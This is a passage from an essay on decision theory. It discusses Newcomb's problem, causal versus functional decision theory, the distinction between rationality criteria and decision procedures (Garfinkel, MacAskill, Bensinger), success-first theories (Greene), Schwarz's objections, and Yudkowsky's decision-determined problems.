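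The philosopher James Joyce defends two-boxing with a conversation between Rachel, who took the $1,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem, and Irene, who refused it and is now rich. When Irene asks, Rachel says she wishes she were more like Irene, because the predictor rewards people of Irene's type. But Rachel is wishing for Irene's options, which doesn't commit her to thinking that Irene chose well. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had similarly concluded that a predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich.

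Yudkowsky replies that Rachel only needs to be someone who refuses the $1,000 to be of Irene's type, so she is not wishing for different genes or a different upbringing. He calls a way of deciding reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it would wish to use another. He doesn't think this is always a fault, since someone might threaten an agent with disaster unless it decides in some foolish way. But he thinks it counts against causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor cares only about what people choose.

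Derek Parfit described a more realistic case. A woman's car breaks down in the desert, and a passing driver would take her home for a reward. She can pay him only after they arrive, and she can't lie convincingly. Once she is home, paying will only leave her poorer, so she knows she won't pay. The driver can tell, and he leaves her there. Yudkowsky supposes that the trip would cost the driver $20 and the reward is $100. If the driver is selfish, he will help only if he thinks the chance of payment is more than one in five. He has no prejudice against rational people, and he needs only some skill at reading faces, not superhuman powers of prediction.

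### Garfinkel's notation and MacAskill's charge

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher sympathetic to causal decision theory, proposed a notation that separates the criterion from the procedure. R_CDT is the criterion that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is a procedure that produces only decisions that are rational under R_CDT. R_CDT favours taking the pill on Monday, and so giving up P_CDT, but it still favours taking both boxes on Wednesday.

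Garfinkel thinks that philosophers who discuss causal decision theory usually mean the criterion, R_CDT, while people who work on AI safety often mean the procedure, P_CDT, because they want to know what sort of algorithm to build. Whether the criterion is correct is a separate question from which algorithm to build, and he knew of no one who accepted R_CDT and also wanted to build machines that always followed P_CDT.

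The best decision procedure to build into other agents can also differ from the best one to adopt oneself. Suppose two identical agents will play a Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Someone who builds both agents should make them cooperate, because this causes each to get $1,000,000. But if one of the agents already exists and can change only herself, becoming cooperative will cost her $1,000 whatever the other does, so by R_CDT she should not change.

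The same reasoning has an odd result if a causal theorist can change herself in time for some predictions but not others. Suppose one predictor examined her last year and another will examine her next week. She can influence only the second prediction, so she should become someone who takes one box from the second predictor and two from the first. Rob Bensinger, who defends functional decision theory, objects that there is no principled reason to divide predictions by date. Garfinkel doesn't see why an awkward procedure should count against the criterion that recommends it.

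The philosopher William MacAskill used the distinction between criteria and procedures to criticize functional decision theory. He thought its defenders were mostly looking for the best decision procedure, whereas causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for judging individual acts. If so, functional decision theory is not their rival. A causal theorist could agree that it is often a good procedure to build into an agent and still hold that R_CDT is the true criterion.

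Yudkowsky and Soares invite this criticism because they call their theory a normative principle for action but also describe a rational agent as one who follows a procedure of asking a particular question. They claim that the theory, together with a suitable model of the world, gives people concrete steps to follow.

Bensinger replied that MacAskill's description does not fit functional decision theory. He distinguished a rule that prescribes an output, however the agent arrives at it, from a rule that prescribes a series of cognitive steps. He argued that the theory is a rule of the first kind, which is partly why it is called "functional" and not "algorithmic". An agent who follows it can cooperate with anyone whose choices match what the theory prescribes in the relevant problems, however they reach those choices.

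This resembles the distinction between an agent function and an agent program, and it shows that functional decision theory need not specify how an agent thinks. But Garfinkel also defines P_CDT by the decisions it produces, not by its steps, so a rule about outputs can still be a procedure in his sense. He said his own distinction was between a normative claim and a decision-making process. To compete with R_CDT, functional decision theory therefore needs a normative claim, which we can call R_FDT, that the choices it prescribes are the rational ones.

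Bensinger does make such a claim, since he says that researchers like him care mainly about the criterion. MacAskill's charge therefore doesn't defeat the theory on Bensinger's reading, but it raises the question of what one-boxers' wealth can prove. Causal theorists already accept that this wealth is a reason to become a one-boxer. It supports R_FDT only if the best procedure is somehow linked to the true criterion.

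### Whether self-effacement is a fault

Garfinkel set out the argument that would supply this link.

1. Over their lifetimes, agents who implement P_CDT get less expected utility than agents who implement certain other procedures.
2. Agents should implement the procedure that will get them the most expected utility.
3. So agents should not implement P_CDT.
4. If agents should not implement the procedure that corresponds to a criterion, the criterion is false.
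5. So R_CDT is false.

A causal theorist can accept the first three steps, at least if she expects to meet enough predictors. The fourth step, which Garfinkel calls "No Self-Effacement", is the premise that a true criterion cannot be self-effacing. He sees no reason to accept it if one doesn't already find it intuitive. Most moral philosophers do not think utilitarianism is false merely because people do more good when they don't try to calculate what will do the most good.

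Bensinger thinks the causal theorist's position is worse than the utilitarian's. A utilitarian can follow rules of thumb to achieve utilitarian aims, but Bensinger argues that a causal theorist has to abandon her theory completely, even as a guide to which rules to follow. The boxes show why a rule of thumb would not be enough. Omar would take his umbrella on a clear morning if he noticed that following his rule would lose him half a unit. Suppose someone's rule was to take one box, but she dropped it whenever she noticed that taking both would bring her $1,000 more. She would drop it in front of the boxes, and the predictor would have foreseen this. To get the million, she has to keep to one box even when she sees exactly what causal decision theory recommends and why.

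The difference is real, but ethics has similar cases. Railton's demon would give consequentialists reason to abandon their theory entirely. Railton holds that this would not refute consequentialism, and anyone who agrees can likewise hold that the predictor does not refute causal decision theory.

Garfinkel also gives a reason to reject the fourth premise, the principle that it is irrational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. He calls this "Don't Make Things Worse" and illustrates it with a version of a case that MacAskill had used against functional decision theory. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion times puts a million dollars in a transparent box if he expects a woman to open it, and a bomb if he expects her not to. She sees a bomb. According to functional decision theory, she should open the box, even though she will die painfully if she does and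 will go home to her family if she leaves.

Before the prediction, she might reasonably take a pill that would make her open the box whatever she saw. If we value her life at less than 10¹⁸ dollars, an almost certain million is worth a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. But if taking the pill is rational, No Self-Effacement implies that opening the box with the bomb in it is also rational. This contradicts Don't Make Things Worse, so anyone who approves of the pill must reject at least one of the two principles. Garfinkel finds Don't Make Things Worse far more convincing, but admits that he can appeal only to intuition.

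Defenders of functional decision theory answer that the bomb example is misleading. Abram Demski, whom Bensinger quotes, compares a woman who complains about the bomb to a gambler who complains after losing a bet with overwhelming odds in his favour. He thinks we should state how people get into a situation before we judge their decisions, then assess how well they do across everything that might have happened. On this view, the bomb should count for very little. But the woman can still avoid her loss by walking away, which a gambler who has already lost can't do.

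Another participant in the exchange pointed out that Don't Make Things Worse sounds just as plausible when read as a claim about policies or people, for example that a rational person would never do something that definitely makes things worse. R_CDT can recommend taking the pill, so it conflicts with that version. The principle therefore supports R_CDT only if it is about individual decisions. Garfinkel replied that his intuition had always been about individual decisions.

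### Success-first decision theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) offers another way to connect procedures to rationality. Greene thinks a decision theorist should work like a scientist testing a drug, who varies the treatment, controls for everything that doesn't depend on it, and measures what happens. The experiments are imaginary, and the description of each problem determines their results.

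In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether we vary the agent's act or her decision theory. If we vary the act, we have to hold the contents of box B fixed, because the act has no effect on them. Everyone who takes both boxes then gets $1,000 more than she would have got by taking one. If we vary the decision theory, the experiment starts before the prediction, and the contents of box B depend on which theory we give her. Agents whose theory recommends taking one box then usually get $1,000,000, and the others usually get $1,000. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks one can favour one-boxing without accepting evidential decision theory.

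In Greene's sense, a theory is success-first if we justify it by how well its users do. Greene's main argument for varying theories is that it seems odd for rationality to be a hindrance. If several people have the same goals and we remove all differences in their abilities, beliefs and luck, we might expect the most rational of them to do best. A causal theorist can say that this expectation is wrong when a predictor is involved. Greene accepts that this position is consistent, but thinks that those who hold it should admit that rational agents do worse, without claiming that the predictor rewards irrationality as such, since he rewards people whom he expects to take one box.

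Earlier philosophers proposed success-first theories, but Greene finds problems with all of them. David Gauthier proposed that people should carry out a plan if adopting it maximized expected utility at some earlier time, but he did not specify the time. Before the prediction, the best plan would be to take one box, while afterwards it would be to take two. Edward McClennen's agents keep resolutions they have actually made, which doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes.

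Christopher Meacham therefore asked what people would have bound themselves to do, given the beliefs they held before they had any evidence. In the causal version of his theory, the answer depends on whether the prediction has already happened, and someone with no evidence has no clear way to assign a probability to that.

Functional decision theory avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on when the prediction was made. Greene's approach does, because no theory an agent adopts can affect a prediction made before she was born. An experiment could still show that it is better to produce agents who take one box, but Greene would say the experiment tests whatever produces the agents, not how rationally they decide.

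Greene also applies the approach to agents with limits. An act has the same results however someone chose it, so the best act for a player with ten seconds to think is also the best for a player with unlimited time. To account for the time limit, we have to vary the decision theory and see which does best given the player's abilities and the time available. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's search for the best program for a given machine. If we also vary theories when judging unlimited agents, a single method covers both cases, but this does not show that a causal theorist is wrong to judge acts separately.

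### Which successes count

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that one theory makes agents more successful than the others, because which theory does best depends on how we measure success. An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows why. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information about her and her victim unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only the payment can stop it, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she always recognizes people who would pay, but wrongly predicts that 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse will pay.

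| | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being blackmailed | 100% | 0.09% |
| Loss if blackmailed | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss | $1,000 | $900 |

People who would refuse to pay lose $100 less on average, so under functional decision theory a victim should refuse even with the blackmail letter in her hand. But among people who have received a letter, those who pay end up $999,000 better off. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

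Schwarz agrees that the average across all these people matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do well over its lifetime. The engineer should consider how the agent's dispositions affect the problems it will face. But even by this standard, functional decision theory isn't always the best design, because someone might punish agents for using it. And a design can be the best one for the engineer even if the resulting agent makes some wrong choices.

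The engineer could also leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent cares about. Suppose two identical prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causal agent confesses. If she cares equally about both sentences, she compares the total years served. When the other prisoner stays silent, that total is 2 if she also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. When the other confesses, it is 10 whatever she does. So silence is never worse and may be much better. Similarly, a blackmail victim with enough pride might prefer ruin to paying. Schwarz would build causal agents with concerns like these, and he thinks evolution may have done much the same with people. This is a good answer to the engineer, but it doesn't help a selfish prisoner decide, because expected utility theory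 takes her values as given.

In another of Schwarz's examples, following functional decision theory seems to make an agent's life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable, so under the theory he should have children. But he already exists, and a causal theorist in his position could stay childless and be happier.

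Schwarz also objects that the theory is incomplete. To compare her options, the agent has to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it does not give. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians can derive anything from an impossible assumption, including that box B is both full and empty. Functional decision theory needs a more limited way to reason from such assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares do not provide one, and Schwarz notes that they present finding one as the main open problem for their theory.

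Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every problem, since a predictor could reward agents for following any given theory. They claim only that functional decision theory seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem itself. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist would not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control when she chooses. He knows of no independent definition of fairness under which functional decision theory always does best.

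### When the steps of thought affect the payoff

Yudkowsky's earlier work states the idea of fairness more exactly. He calls a problem decision-determined if the only facts about the agent that affect the payoff are the choices she makes in the decisions she faces, including choices she hasn't made yet. The payoff may also depend on chance, so a predictor can make mistakes. If the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed, the problem is also action-determined. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor fills the boxes before the agent acts.

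No agent can systematically do better than a causal agent in action-determined problems. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria who knows exactly how the problem works. She calculates how much people who make each choice can expect to get, then makes the choice with the highest expected amount. In Newcomb's problem, she takes only box B. No other way of deciding does systematically better in decision-determined problems, though a causal theorist can still deny that her choices are rational.

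Two programs that always make the same choices get the same expected payoff in a decision-determined problem, but not in every problem with a predictor. In a footnote to his original article, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves box B empty if he expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. So someone who takes only box B after tossing a coin will probably get nothing, while someone who takes only box B after thinking about it will probably get a million.

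One of Yudkowsky's examples, which rewards choosing alphabetically, makes the point more clearly. Box A is opaque and contains a million dollars only if the predictor expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. Suppose the predictor is always right and box B holds $2,000. Alice always takes whatever comes first in the alphabet, so she takes box A and gets a million dollars. Beth takes box A because she has worked out that people who take it tend to get rich, and she gets nothing.

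Alice and Beth made the same choice, so a theory that ranks only the options "take A" and "take B" can't explain why one of them is rich. Gloria can't use her method either, because the amount people can expect from box A isn't fixed. If Beth realizes that the prize is only for people who don't calculate, she should take box B and its $2,000. This is the best choice for someone who calculates, but Beth would have done better not to calculate.

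If the agent hears about the prize in advance and can change how she decides, she can still use expected utility to compare procedures. She should then adopt a rule of choosing alphabetically for this one occasion. But to make this comparison, she has to know which steps of thought the predictor rewards, and no theory of choice contains that information.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the prize shows that it is rational to choose alphabetically, because the predictor is prejudiced in favour of one way of thinking. Greene also excludes such problems when comparing decision theories, and likens them to a drug trial in which someone poisons only the patients who receive the drug. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to find the best theory in general, but someone choosing a procedure for real use can't ignore a reward or penalty just because it is unfair.

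Outcomes in ordinary problems can also depend on how people think. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the desert case is not purely decision-determined, because how much people blush may depend on how they reason, and some may wrongly believe that they will pay. The hotel's price of $149 could depend only on which rooms the shopper would book at which prices. But if the hotel's website charged more to people who opened only a few listings, the price would depend on how she searched, even if she booked the same room.

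The effort of thinking has the same effect without a predictor. Even on dark mornings, when Ruth and Omar make the same choice, Ruth ends up worse off because she thinks more. So once effort counts, even the umbrella problem is not decision-determined, and nobody can tell which procedure does best without knowing how much effort each one takes.
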